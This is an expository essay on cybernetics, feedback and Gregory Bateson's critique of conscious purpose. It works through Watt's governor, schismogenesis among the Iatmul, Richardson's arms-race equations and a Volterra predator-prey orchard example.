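# Second-order cybernetics and the critique of conscious purpose amplified by technology

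## Feedback, steady states and runaway

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies, with a focus on circular chains of cause and effect. It took shape in the United States in the 1940s among mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and a few anthropologists. Second-order cybernetics grew out of it around 1970 and treats the observer as part of the system being studied. Some of the same people also developed a critique of deliberate planning. The English anthropologist Gregory Bateson gave the fullest version. He argued that people who set out to control a forest, a family or a national economy see only part of it, belong to it themselves, and tend to harm it. He thought modern technology lets them do more harm, and faster.

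The vocabulary of the argument comes from engineering, and one old machine illustrates most of it.

### The governor

*Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) gives the example of a textile mill where one steam engine powers several looms and must run at a steady speed. Connecting another loom slows the engine, which disturbs the weaving on all the others. James Watt's governor corrects the speed automatically. It is a vertical spindle that turns with the engine and carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and, through a sliding sleeve, partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows, the balls sink, the valve opens and the speed recovers.

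Speed moves the arms, the arms move the valve, the valve sets the flow of steam, and the steam sets the speed. The chain of causes closes on itself, which is all that circular causation means. Bateson (1972), in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, described the engine in these terms and drew the moral that matters later: one quantity stays put because another moves. (Bateson wrote of the fuel supply. In Watt's engine the governor acts on the steam.)

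The speed stays only nearly constant, and the reason is instructive. Once the arms have settled, their angle $\theta$ from the vertical satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,n^2\omega^2},$$

where $\omega$ is the engine's speed, $n$ the gear ratio between engine and spindle, $l$ the length of the arms and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. Each speed therefore goes with one angle, and each angle with one valve opening. An extra loom needs extra steam, extra steam needs a lower angle, and the arms hang lower only if the engine runs slower. A governor that held the speed perfectly constant would never move its own valve. Weinberger concludes that the device is better understood as matching steam to load than as fixing a speed.

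James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the general theory in 1868. Maxwell, in *On Governors*, gave the final speed of a machine with a simple regulator as

$$V + \frac{P - R}{F},$$

where $V$ is the normal speed, $P$ the driving power, $R$ the resistance and $F$ the strength of the regulator's response. A bigger $F$ means a smaller error, though never a zero one. (Maxwell also treated a second type, in which the correction keeps building for as long as the error lasts. That type does restore the exact speed.) The obvious temptation is to turn up the strength. Maxwell warned that past some limit a disturbance stops dying away and becomes a jerking oscillation that grows until the governor hits the end of its travel. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin had seen this happen with an adjustable governor, which began to dance while the main shaft jerked.

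### Loops that correct and loops that amplify

Negative feedback is a loop in which a change sets off effects that counteract it. For example, a person who finds the shower too cold turns the tap toward hot, waits for the new mixture to come through the pipe, and adjusts again. If the error is $e$ degrees and each adjustment shifts the temperature by $k$ times the error, the next error is $(1-k)e$, so $k$ determines how the error changes. In the table, a positive number means the water is too cold and a negative number means it is too hot.

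| $k$ | Error after each adjustment | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | The error shrinks steadily |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | The bather overshoots, but by less each time |
| 2.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 | The bather overshoots by more each time |
| −0.5 | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.75 | The bather turns the tap the wrong way and the error grows |

These are the four kinds of disturbance that Maxwell listed for engines. The bather in the third row always turns the tap toward the right temperature but still ends up alternately frozen and scalded. A real tap, like Maxwell's governor, would reach its stop first.

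The last row is positive feedback, a loop in which a change sets off effects that increase it. In Bateson and Mead (1976), *For God's Sake, Margaret*, a conversation with the editor Stewart Brand, the anthropologist Margaret Mead recalled a case from the psychiatrist Milton Erickson in which a girl's quarrels and headaches alienated her friends, which led to more quarrels. Runaway is the accelerating growth that follows if nothing checks such a loop. When a microphone is placed in front of its own loudspeaker, a faint hum grows into a howl within a second or two, until the amplifier reaches its limit. Bateson thought living systems were full of potential runaways that other loops hold in check. Every species, for example, can in principle multiply exponentially. If the thrushes in a wood are killed off, in Bateson's example, some parts of the balance will change exponentially until they reach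 a new stopping place, which may be disastrous.

Social scientists knew about amplifying loops before they knew about negative feedback. Bateson had found one in New Guinea in the 1930s and named it schismogenesis, a growing division between people who each react to the other's reactions. He recalled in 1976 that he had wondered why such systems did not all blow up. The answer was negative feedback, which he first heard of in 1942.

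Homeostasis means keeping one variable nearly constant by letting others change. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word in the 1920s for the body's self-regulation. On a cold day, a person's temperature stays close to 37 degrees because blood flow to the skin falls and the muscles shiver. Weinberger points out that body temperature and blood pressure are not strictly constant, but rise and fall with the body's demand for energy, much as the engine's speed changes with its load.

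### Purpose made respectable

Scientists of the 1930s distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by the ends they serve, because it seemed to require a cause that came after its effect. An arrow, for example, would fly because of a target it had not yet reached. Bateson wrote *Naven*, a 1936 study of the Iatmul people of New Guinea, under a rule that forbade such explanations.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, spent part of the war on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*), but it set Wiener thinking about feedback, in which a machine acts to close the gap between its present state and an intended one. He and Bigelow developed this idea in a short philosophical paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth,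 Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behavior purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but most machines do not. A clock runs in an orderly way but toward no particular goal, and a gun serves its owner's purpose but has none of its own.

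They then narrowed "teleological" to mean purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback. The torpedo qualifies because the angle between its heading and the target keeps changing its course. A snake striking at a frog does not, because it aims beforehand and strikes too quickly to correct its path. The present error causes the present correction, so the explanation does not require causes to act backward in time. The "goal" is the state in which the error would be zero. Bateson later called the idea "a solution to the problem of purpose."

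How much this solves is debatable. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their definition of purposeful behavior was vague but defended the concept as useful. Their phrase "may be interpreted" also leaves open who does the interpreting, a question that second-order cybernetics took up.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) also describes how feedback can defeat a purpose. It gives the hypothetical example of a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, turns back too hard, overshoots further and misses. The paper compares this machine with patients who have cerebellar disease. When such a patient is asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings wider and wider until the water spills. Both examples belong in the third row of the shower table, because the purpose is clear and the feedback is working, but the action fails because the correction is badly damped.

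### The controller's place in the loop

The new field spread through meetings of the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation in New York, first in 1942 and then regularly from 1946 to 1953. Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* made the subject famous. He took the field's name from the Greek word for steersman, which is also the root of "governor".

Most cyberneticians applied the method to control problems, working on servomechanisms, signal filters and computers. Glanville, in *Second Order Cybernetics*, calls this first-order cybernetics, in which the observer describes a system as if from outside, and accepts that it is enough for many control problems. A minority asked what happens when the controller is part of the system. In the 1976 conversation, Bateson drew the difference as a box with an input and an output. He placed the engineer outside, working on the box, and placed Wiener, Mead and himself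 inside it. Bateson and Mead were hardly neutral witnesses, and they counted Wiener on their side even though he had designed gun predictors, which suggests that the split was not simply between engineers and everyone else.

Glanville makes the minority's point with a thermostat. The sensor switches the heater, and the heater's warmth switches the sensor, so each controls the other. Glanville suspects that people usually call the sensor the controller only because it uses less energy. An engineer could fairly reply that whoever turns the thermostat's dial controls the whole loop, but that person is also responding to the temperature. Bateson said much the same of Watt's engine. The governor acts on the engine, but the engine's speed, which the governor's earlier action helped to set, determines what the governor does next. The governor can't control how long an effect takes to travel round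 the circuit, and the stability of the whole depends partly on that delay. Bateson held that a human governor in a social system works under the same limits.

After fieldwork in New Guinea and Bali, Bateson worked with psychiatric patients and dolphins. Mead, who was married to Bateson and worked with him in Bali, urged the American Society for Cybernetics in 1967 to look at itself as a system. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, wrote the field's clearest textbook. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna who ran a laboratory at the University of Illinois, became the main spokesman for second-order cybernetics. Gordon Pask, an English inventor and theorist, built teaching machines and developed a theory of conversation. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis, which defines a living thing as a system that continually produces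 its own components and boundary. Terry Winograd, an American computer scientist, became known for a program that followed instructions in English, but he later rejected the assumptions behind it. Winograd wrote this criticism with Fernando Flores, who had been a minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1935 | Bateson publishes the first paper on schismogenesis |
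| 1942 | Bateson and Mead hear about feedback at a Macy Foundation meeting |
| 1943 | Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow publish their paper on purpose |
| 1946–53 | The Macy conferences on circular causation and feedback |
| 1948 | Wiener's *Cybernetics* |
| 1956 | Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* |
| 1967 | Mead addresses the American Society for Cybernetics |
| 1968 | Bateson chairs a conference on conscious purpose at Burg Wartenstein, Austria |
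| 1972 | Bateson's collected essays, *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* |
| 1974 | Von Foerster's collection *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* |
| 1975 | Pask's *Conversation, Cognition and Learning* |
| 1980 | Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* |
| 1986 | Winograd and Flores's *Understanding Computers and Cognition* |

### Two claims

Two recurring claims in this work are that purposive control of complex systems tends to defeat itself, because the controller is part of the system and sees only part of it, and that technology makes this worse.

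The governor does not prove the first claim and in one way counts against it, because it regulates the engine's speed well even though no part of the engine has one-sided control over the rest. Getting from "no part controls the whole" to "control tends to fail" requires a further premise, that human controllers usually misjudge the loops they act on. Weinberger's example of a bathtub shows how easily that can happen. Water runs in from the tap and out through the drain at equal rates. Widening the drain raises the outflow at first, but the water level then falls, which lowers the pressure and reduces the outflow until it equals the inflow again. Someone who measures the outflow after one minute will report that the change worked, although after ten minutes only the depth of the water will be different. Forcing a variable directly can do more damage. If the engine's speed is held fixed by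 some outside means, the governor's arms stop moving and the valve no longer responds to the load.

The shower table gives the second claim some support. More powerful machinery acts like a larger $k$, so a habit of correction that was safe at 0.5 becomes explosive above 2. But technology also makes measurement faster and better, and a bather who feels the new temperature at once can make small corrections and stop in time. Feedback theory does not determine which effect is stronger, so the second claim depends on whether people's power to act on a system has in fact grown faster than their ability to notice what their actions do to it.

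## Rivalry that feeds on itself

Bateson first found an amplifying loop among the Iatmul, a head-hunting people of the Sepik River in New Guinea. Their villages had between two hundred and a thousand people each and no chiefs. When a man wronged another clan, that clan retaliated, and nobody had the authority to stop the two sides. Men boasted, brawls were common, and clans stole each other's ancestors and worked them into their own mythology. Bateson wanted to know why such villages did not break up.

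### Two ways of growing apart

Bateson set out the idea in a short article in 1935, after a committee of anthropologists had proposed a list of headings for studying contact between cultures. He thought they should start with groups that already live side by side, such as the sexes, the generations or the clans of one village, because the same forces are mild enough there to examine. He compared starting with contact between cultures to studying gravity by watching houses collapse in an earthquake.

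Bateson distinguished two kinds of schismogenesis, or growing division. In the symmetrical kind, each side responds to the other with the same behavior. One clan boasts, the other boasts louder, and the first has to outdo it. In the complementary kind, one side asserts itself and the other gives way, which invites more assertion and then more submission. Bateson expected either kind to end in hostility and breakdown if nothing restrained it. He also described a reciprocal pattern that does not escalate, in which each group sometimes sells sago to the other and sometimes buys it.

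Bateson (1936) described the fieldwork behind the idea in *Naven*. His best case was initiation, which showed both kinds of schismogenesis at once. The older men treated the boys as if they were women, and the boys' meekness drew still harsher treatment, while the two rival halves of the village competed to be the more brutal. Elsewhere the evidence was thin. Iatmul men put on spectacular displays while the women watched and admired, which looks like a complementary pair. But Bateson's only evidence that this contrast fed on itself was that men answered a widow's dirge with cruel caricature, and he did not know how the widow responded. He admitted that he had no carefully collected record of any schismogenesis running its course.

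He still applied the idea widely, to failing marriages, paranoia and European politics. In 1935 he thought the nations of Europe were far advanced in symmetrical rivalry and their social classes in complementary hostility, and he saw dictators whose associates pushed them into ever greater pride. He also listed things that might hold the process back. For example, a squire who plays cricket with his villagers once a year adds a little equal rivalry to an unequal relationship, and this may ease the relationship far more than such a small change would seem likely to.

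### What the naven ceremony does

A naven celebrated the achievements of a *laua*, or sister's child, and its central performer was the *wau*, the mother's brother. Killing an enemy earned the fullest version, but a boy's first canoe or a girl's first fish could earn one too. In the village of Palimbai, Bateson watched two uncles celebrate a canoe. They wore the filthiest widows' skirts and hung lumps of stale sago pancake from their noses. They hobbled about as "mothers" looking for their "child" and fell over with their legs apart, which delighted the village children. Their nephew stayed away so he wouldn't see them shame themselves. If they had found him, they would have rubbed their buttocks down his shin, and he would have owed them shell valuables. In other naven the women wore the men's best feathers and ornaments. One husband complained that his wife had worn the notches off his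 lime stick by grating it in its box, as men do to show pride.

In *Naven* (1936), Bateson suggested that Iatmul society survived because symmetrical and complementary processes counteracted and balanced each other. In an epilogue to the 1958 edition, he called this explanation unsatisfactory because it relied on two separate processes happening to be equal. He had learned from cybernetics to look for a link by which an increase in one process would bring on the other.

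Bateson found this correction in an occasion for naven that his informants mentioned only as an afterthought. A young man who boasts in front of his mother's brother is acting as the older man's rival. If he goes too far, the uncle makes as if to turn his buttocks toward him. This gesture threatens a naven, an extravagant show of submission, so rivalry has set off its opposite. Uncle and nephew usually belong to different clans, so Bateson reasoned that worse rivalry between clans would bring more boasting and more naven, which would partly mend the split. He thought the correction also worked in reverse. When two small boys in the village of Tambunum seemed to their friends to be behaving like lovers, the friends gave them sticks and made them fight.

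This reading is ingenious, but the evidence for it is slight. Bateson had seen only five naven with any ritual in them, and uncles performed in just two. None of the five was a response to boasting. He had never seen an uncle complete the gesture in reply to a boast, because the threat was usually enough. This pattern might fit a good governor, which makes many small corrections and has few crises, but it might also fit a rude family joke that had no effect on clan politics. Bateson conceded that only statistics on rivalry and naven could decide the matter, and that they would be extremely difficult to collect. Guddemi (2009) writes in *The Ecology of the Anthropological Mind* that *Naven* still profoundly influences anthropological theory, but that relatively few anthropologists took up the cybernetic ideas that followed it.

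### Bali

Bateson reported in a 1949 essay that he had found no schismogenic sequences at his next field site, Bali, with one main exception. A Balinese mother would flirt with her small child until the child flung its arms around her neck, and then let her attention wander. If the child threw a tantrum, she watched with amusement. Bateson thought this taught children to distrust any exchange of feeling that grew more intense.

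Adult customs had the same effect. Two men who quarreled went to the office of the rajah's local representative and registered the quarrel, agreeing that whichever of them spoke to the other would pay a fine or make an offering to the gods. This did not reconcile them, but it kept the quarrel from escalating. Nobody could compete for rank, because each person's place in the caste system and the village council was fixed. The people of Bajoeng Gede explained the old ditch around their village by saying that an enemy would come to fight, find the ditch, and there would be no fight. Bateson noted that the music did not build to a climax either.

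If Bateson was right, the Iatmul let rivalry build until it provoked a correction, while the Balinese stopped it from building. But he worked in Bali under Dutch rule, when the rajahs could no longer make war on each other, and he acknowledged that a Balinese kingdom had conquered the neighboring island of Lombok in the eighteenth century. Even if Balinese customs restrained quarrels between neighbors, they did not prevent soldiers and militias from killing roughly 80,000 people on the island in 1965 and 1966, during a nationwide purge of communists.

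### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English Quaker and physicist best known for the mathematics of weather, was meanwhile writing equations for the same kind of loop. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, traces them to Richardson's service in an ambulance unit during the First World War. They describe the armaments $x$ and $y$ of two countries:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h.$$

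- $k$ and $l$ are the defense coefficients, which measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. (This $k$ has nothing to do with the one in the shower example.)
- $a$ and $b$ stand for fatigue and expense, which slow a country down more the more it already has.
- $g$ and $h$ are grievances. A positive number means that a country is dissatisfied, and a negative one that it is content.

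Arming stops when both rates are zero, which happens at

$$x_0 = \frac{bg + kh}{ab - kl}, \qquad y_0 = \frac{lg + ah}{ab - kl}.$$

To find out whether a disturbance from that point dies away, let $X = x - x_0$ and $Y = y - y_0$. The grievances cancel, leaving $dX/dt = kY - aX$ and $dY/dt = lX - bY$. Differentiating the first equation and using the second to remove $Y$ gives

$$\frac{d^2X}{dt^2} + (a+b)\frac{dX}{dt} + (ab - kl)X = 0.$$

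A solution of the form $e^{\lambda t}$ requires $\lambda^2 + (a+b)\lambda + (ab - kl) = 0$. Both roots are real, with sum $-(a+b)$ and product $ab - kl$. If $ab > kl$, both roots are negative and the disturbance dies away. If $ab < kl$, one root is positive and the disturbance grows.

The condition also makes sense without the algebra. Suppose the first country adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The second country, once it has fully adjusted, adds $l/b$ units. The first then wants $(k/a)(l/b)$ more in response. If $kl/ab$ is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the race levels off. If it is above 1, each round is larger and the result is runaway.

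When the two countries are identical and start at the same level, the equations reduce to $dx/dt = (k-a)x + g$. The table shows four such pairs over twenty years, with $a = 0.2$ per year throughout.

| $k$ | $g$ | Arms on each side at the start | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 60 | 443, having doubled every 6.9 years |
| 0.1 | 5 | 60 | 51, on the way to a fixed level of 50 |
| 0.3 | −5 | 60 | 124, and rising |
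| 0.3 | −5 | 40 | 0, reached after sixteen years |

In the last two rows, both countries are content. They disarm if they start below 50 and enter an arms race if they start above it. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quotes Richardson's comment on such cases that much of what people condemn as aggressive intent is really defensiveness.

The lead a country gains by arming does not last either. If the pair in the first row had started at 80 and 40, both would have about 120 after seven years, with their total doubled and the gap between them almost gone.

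Bateson read Richardson in 1939 and tried to restate schismogenesis in Richardson's terms, but he picked the wrong version for symmetrical rivalry. He used the "rivalry" equations, in which a country responds to the other's lead, $y - x$, instead of to the other's whole armament. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that this system is always stable, because the country behind catches up and the stimulus disappears. Boasting escalates only if each side wants to be ahead or is frightened by the other's total. Bateson's equation for complementary schismogenesis works better. It reverses the sign, so whoever is ahead pushes further ahead while the other drops back, and the gap widens exponentially when fatigue is weak enough.

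### The fit to 1909–13

Taken literally, $x$ cannot be negative, but the equations sometimes make it so. In *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, a 1938 letter to *Nature*, Richardson therefore redefined $x$ as threats minus cooperation, counting trade, travel and correspondence as cooperation. He then tested the model on the defense budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed that the two alliances had the same coefficients and that cooperation between them stayed constant. Under these assumptions, the yearly increase in their combined spending should form a straight line when plotted against the spending itself.

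Plotted against the alliances' combined arms spending, the yearly growth in that spending fell very nearly on a straight line. The line had a slope of about 0.73 per year and reached zero growth at about £195 million, which Richardson took as the amount of spending that goodwill between the alliances could offset. At that slope, the excess over £195 million should roughly double each year.

| Year | Combined spending (£ million) | Excess over 195 |
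|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 | 4.2 |
| 1910 | 204.8 | 9.8 |
| 1911 | 214.9 | 19.9 |
| 1912 | 238.7 | 43.7 |
| 1913 | 289.0 | 94.0 |

Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson as being "incredulous about the marvelously good fit." Some doubt is justified, because five budgets give only four points, and a straight line can always be drawn through two of them. Adding the alliances together also hides whether each reacted to the other, which is the question at issue. Germany spent slightly less in 1911 than in 1909, although France and Russia had raised their joint budget by £12.5 million. Germany alone then accounted for more than half of the final year's increase. The figures also leave out Britain, whose naval rivalry with Germany was the most famous arms race of the period.

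Smith raises the more general difficulty that arms spending in two countries would also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry and generals pushed it up for domestic reasons, even if neither country reacted to the other. Later tests on longer runs of data have found limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan appeared to fit well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

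### Do arms races lead to war?

The equations do not represent a decision to fight, so the link between arms races and war needs separate evidence. Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. The modern debate began with political scientist Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which examined which of 99 serious disputes involving great powers became wars. Paul Diehl reworked the question in a 1983 article with the same main title and got a very different answer.

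| | Wars among disputes after an arms race | Wars among other disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Two choices explain much of the difference. Wallace counted pairs of countries, so each world war entered the table many times, as France against Germany, Russia against Germany and so on. Diehl merged such pairs. Wallace also measured an arms race by multiplying the two countries' growth rates in military spending, so a very steep rise on one side could count as a race. Diehl required both countries to have raised spending by an average of at least 8 percent a year over the previous three years.

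Diehl's choices are better, because a world war is one event and an arms race requires both sides to arm. With only 12 cases in the top group, though, his figures cannot rule out a moderate effect. They do show that 10 of the 13 wars came without a mutual buildup. Neither design can separate arming that causes a war from arming by governments that already expect one. Researchers now mostly think that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, such as disputes over territory, but still disagree about whether they cause wars or are only a symptom of the hostility that does.

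### Versailles and the computers

In April 1966 Bateson applied the argument to the Cold War in a lecture at Sacramento State College, "From Versailles to Cybernetics." He named the making of the Treaty of Versailles and the discovery of cybernetics as the two most important events of his lifetime, and left out the atomic bomb. He explained the choice by comparing history to a house with a thermostat. The weather cools the house and the furnace warms it again, but neither changes the thermostat's setting. He thought most historical events were like the weather, and that the important ones changed the setting by changing how people regard and trust one another.

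In Bateson's account, the Treaty of Versailles broke a promise to Germany. He said that the publicist George Creel guessed Germany would surrender if it heard soft terms, and gave President Wilson fourteen points to announce. Germany surrendered, but the Allies continued their blockade and then imposed a punitive treaty. Bateson held that treachery in peacemaking is worse than trickery in battle because an offer of terms is a message about the war, not a move within it. People who can no longer believe such messages have lost their means of ending the conflict. He compared the result to the house of Atreus in Greek tragedy, whose younger members live amid a feud they did not see begin.

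The historical account is imprecise. Wilson and his advisers drew up the Fourteen Points, while Creel ran the publicity, and many historians reject the idea that the treaty made a second war inevitable. But the distinction between moves and settings is a good one, and Richardson's equations make it exact. The armaments $x$ and $y$ are the moves, and the coefficients and grievances are the settings. If both countries scrapped every weapon, $x$ would immediately start to grow at the rate $g$ and $y$ at the rate $h$. Richardson concluded that disarmament without satisfaction does not last.

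Bateson's warning about computers rests on the same distinction. Several foreign ministries, he said, were using game theory and computers to choose their policies. Their analysts worked out the apparent rules of international rivalry, entered each nation's strength, weapons and grievances, and asked which move would be least likely to lose. Officials are somewhat tempted to obey the answer because it makes them a little less responsible for the outcome. But in obeying it, they affirm the rules that their own analysts put in. Rival governments do the same, and the rules become more and more rigid. "The problem is to change the rules," Bateson told the audience. His argument applies even when the computer's advice is sound, because sound advice on how to act within the rules gives a government another reason to keep following them.

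Bateson named no government and no program, and he was unfair to game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game-theoretic model of an arms race, each country does better by arming whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had armed. Anyone who works this out has a reason to want different rules. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had already used strategic reasoning to argue for arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Bateson's warning does hold for a program that ranks a list of moves, because it will not recommend a treaty unless somebody has put one on the list.

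### Races that stop

Real arms races end, whereas an unstable pair of Richardson equations describes escalation that never stops. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed at Washington to limit their battleships and scrapped vessels they were still building. The agreement held until Japan withdrew in the mid-1930s. The American nuclear stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and then shrank, while the Soviet one kept growing for almost two more decades. The American count of long-range warheads alone, however, rose in the 1970s. Neither case looks like rivals matching each other's buildup until the system breaks down.

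Exhaustion is fairly easy to add to the model. Richardson's fatigue term grows in proportion to armaments, so armaments still grow without limit if fear is strong enough. If fatigue grows faster than armaments, as it must when a budget nears its limit, the curve levels off. Bateson objected to the idea of unlimited growth for a different reason. In the Bali essay he suggested that a rivalry may build to a climax that releases the tension, and that the hope of this release draws the rivals on. He thought this hope was often strong in war, although very few participants in a modern war ever find the release.

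A decision to stop is harder to include, because it changes the coefficients from outside the equations. Richardson knew this, and Smith quotes his remark that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think." On that reading, the model covers the stretches between decisions and cannot predict when someone will stop to think, but it explains fairly well why those stretches can be dangerous even when nobody wants a war.

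Bateson had allowed for that possibility in 1935, when he wrote that the people who made policy for nations and classes might become conscious of the process they were caught in and cooperate to solve it. He thought this unlikely, because anthropology and social psychology lacked the prestige to advise them. The negotiators at Washington had managed it thirteen years earlier without such advice. Their treaty is a difficulty for Bateson's later case against conscious purpose, because deliberate planning stopped the race.

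## Bateson's argument that conscious purpose sees only part of the circuit

Bateson set out his case against conscious purpose in a lecture and a position paper. He gave the lecture, "Conscious Purpose versus Nature," in London at a congress on the "dialectics of liberation." He wrote the paper, "Effects of Conscious Purpose on Human Adaptation," as twenty numbered points for a conference he chaired at Burg Wartenstein in July 1968. *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* dates the lecture to August 1968, but the film archive entry for Villon Films' *Dialectics Of Liberation* gives 17 July 1967, which must be right because the congress met that month. The lecture therefore came a year before the paper. It is also much bolder, claiming that a lack of systemic wisdom "is always punished," while the paper mostly describes what "may" happen and what "tends to" escape notice.

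### The steps

By conscious purpose Bateson meant awareness that selects information by what serves a goal. The argument of the position paper runs roughly as follows.

1. Bodies, societies and ecosystems are homeostatic: their interlocking loops hold some variables steady and keep potential runaways in check.
2. Consciousness influences action, but it receives only a small sample of what goes on in the mind, and the sample is not random.
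3. Purpose does much of the selecting.
4. Purposeful reasoning runs in a line: D is desirable, B leads to C, C leads to D, so do B. A person who reasons this way notices an arc, a stretch of the loop cut off from the rest.
5. Someone who sets out to change one variable is therefore likely to act without understanding the network that holds it in place.

Bateson illustrated the loops with Prohibition. When the United States outlawed alcohol, bootleggers restored the supply, and the police changed to deal with the bootleggers. He reasoned that by the time repeal came up, the bootleggers would want the ban to stay and the police might too, though he offered no evidence about what the police wanted. He compared this to addiction, in which the body adjusts to a drug until it needs the drug.

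In the London lecture, Bateson supports the second step with the example of a television set. The set cannot show on its screen everything that happens inside it, because reporting on more of the circuitry takes more circuitry, which then needs reporting too. He was right that the report can never be complete, but his further claim that each extra report lowers the percentage of events reported is not always true. Suppose a set has 1,000 internal events and shows 100 of them. If a new circuit shows 10 more events but adds 200 of its own, the share shown falls from 10 percent to 9.2 percent. If it adds only 50, the share rises to 10.5 percent.

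Bateson used medicine to illustrate the third step. Doctors decide to get rid of polio, find a vaccine, and move the money to cancer. He said they end up with a "bag of tricks," some of them very valuable, but little understanding of the body as a self-correcting whole. Polio was an odd example, since the vaccine works by triggering one of the body's own protective loops.

Bateson's argument has a gap before its conclusion. If living systems absorb disturbances, which is the first step of the argument, then ignorance of the loops should usually do little harm. A weaver can connect another loom to Watt's engine without knowing that the governor exists. To explain how ignorance leads to damage, Bateson needed disturbances too big for the loops to absorb.

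### Why the old habit became dangerous

Bateson presented the next part of the paper as three reasons for urgency, but it also fills that gap. He said that people have always been purposeful, but that three circumstances now made their purposefulness matter more.

In evolution, most adaptation has altered the organism, though some animals have moved elsewhere or built nests. People instead change their surroundings. They build cities, and they create nearly single-species environments for the plants and animals they live on, such as cornfields and batteries of hens. Technology has shifted the "power ratio" between purpose and the environment, so that people can wreck themselves and their environment "with the very best of conscious intentions."

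Bateson's remaining reason concerns institutions such as companies, trusts, unions, political parties and nations, which he called "self-maximizing entities." The law treats many of them as persons, but he thought they were "aggregates of parts of persons." When a Mr. Smith enters the boardroom, his colleagues expect him to think only about the company's purposes and to set aside whatever else he knows or cares about. Bateson was glad to say that people never do this entirely.

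Four decades later, the anthropologist Phillip Guddemi went through the paper point by point in *Conscious Purpose in 2010* (Guddemi, 2010). By Guddemi's definition, A has power over B when B must adjust to A more than A must adjust to B. People with little power over a forest have to notice changes in it, while people with great power can ignore them for years. If so, growing power reduces the pressure to notice, which would support the claim that technology makes the damage worse. Guddemi concedes that some societies with simple tools also damaged their surroundings. On Mr. Smith, Guddemi adds that company lawyers have turned fiduciary duty, originally a duty to put someone else's interests before one's own, into a reason for taking no more environmental care than regulations demand.

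### An orchard in numbers

Volterra's principle, a result in ecology, gives the conclusion an exact form. López-Gómez and Muñoz-Hernández (2026) recount its origin in *Uniqueness of coexistence states in diffusive predator-prey models*. The zoologist Umberto D'Ancona had noticed that sharks and rays made up a larger share of the catch in Adriatic ports during the First World War, when there was less fishing. At Fiume their share rose from 11.9 percent in 1914 to 36.4 percent in 1918, then fell to 10.7 percent by 1923. D'Ancona asked the mathematician Vito Volterra for an explanation, which Volterra published in 1926.

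The same mathematics applies to an orchard. Let $x$ be the number of pests, $y$ the number of predators that eat them, and let time run in months:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1 - 0.01y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(0.001x - 0.5).$$

Without predators, the pests would multiply at a rate of 1 per month, and each predator lowers that rate by 0.01. Without pests to eat, the predators would die off at a rate of 0.5, and each pest raises their growth rate by 0.001. The two populations rise and fall in a repeating cycle.

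The averages over a cycle take one line each. Dividing the second equation by $y$ gives

$$\frac{d(\ln y)}{dt} = 0.001x - 0.5.$$

After a full cycle $y$ is back where it started, so the left side adds up to zero, and the average of $0.001x$ must be 0.5. The average number of pests is therefore 500. In the same way, the first equation gives an average of 100 predators. Oddly, the pests' own birth rate has no effect on their average number. They average 500 because that is how much food the predators need to replace their dead.

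Now a grower sprays continuously, killing both species at a rate of 0.2. The pests' growth rate falls from 1 to 0.8 and the predators' death rate rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so the averages become

$$\bar{x} = \frac{0.7}{0.001} = 700, \qquad \bar{y} = \frac{0.8}{0.01} = 80.$$

The spray has raised the average number of pests by 40 percent. *The paradox of Vito Volterra's predator-prey model* (Ginoux, 2018) gives Volterra's more general formula, in which the two species can die at different rates. It yields the following averages for the orchard.

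| What the spray kills | Average pests | Average predators |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 100 |
| Both, at rate 0.2 | 700 | 80 |
| Pests only, at rate 0.2 | 500 | 80 |
| Predators only, at rate 0.2 | 700 | 100 |
| Both, at rate 0.9 | 1,400 | 10 |
| Both, at rate 1.1 | 0 | 0 |

Even a spray that spares every predator leaves the average number of pests unchanged. Spraying harder makes things steadily worse, until the poison kills pests faster than they can breed and both species die out. The last row makes it hard to draw a simple moral about control.

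The grower has good reason to be misled. If the orchard has 500 pests and 100 predators when the weaker spraying of both species begins, the pests drop to about 454 in the first month and stay below 500 for about two months. By then only 63 predators are left, and the pests pass 1,000 in the sixth month. A count after four weeks would confirm that spraying kills pests, which is true of one arc of the circuit.

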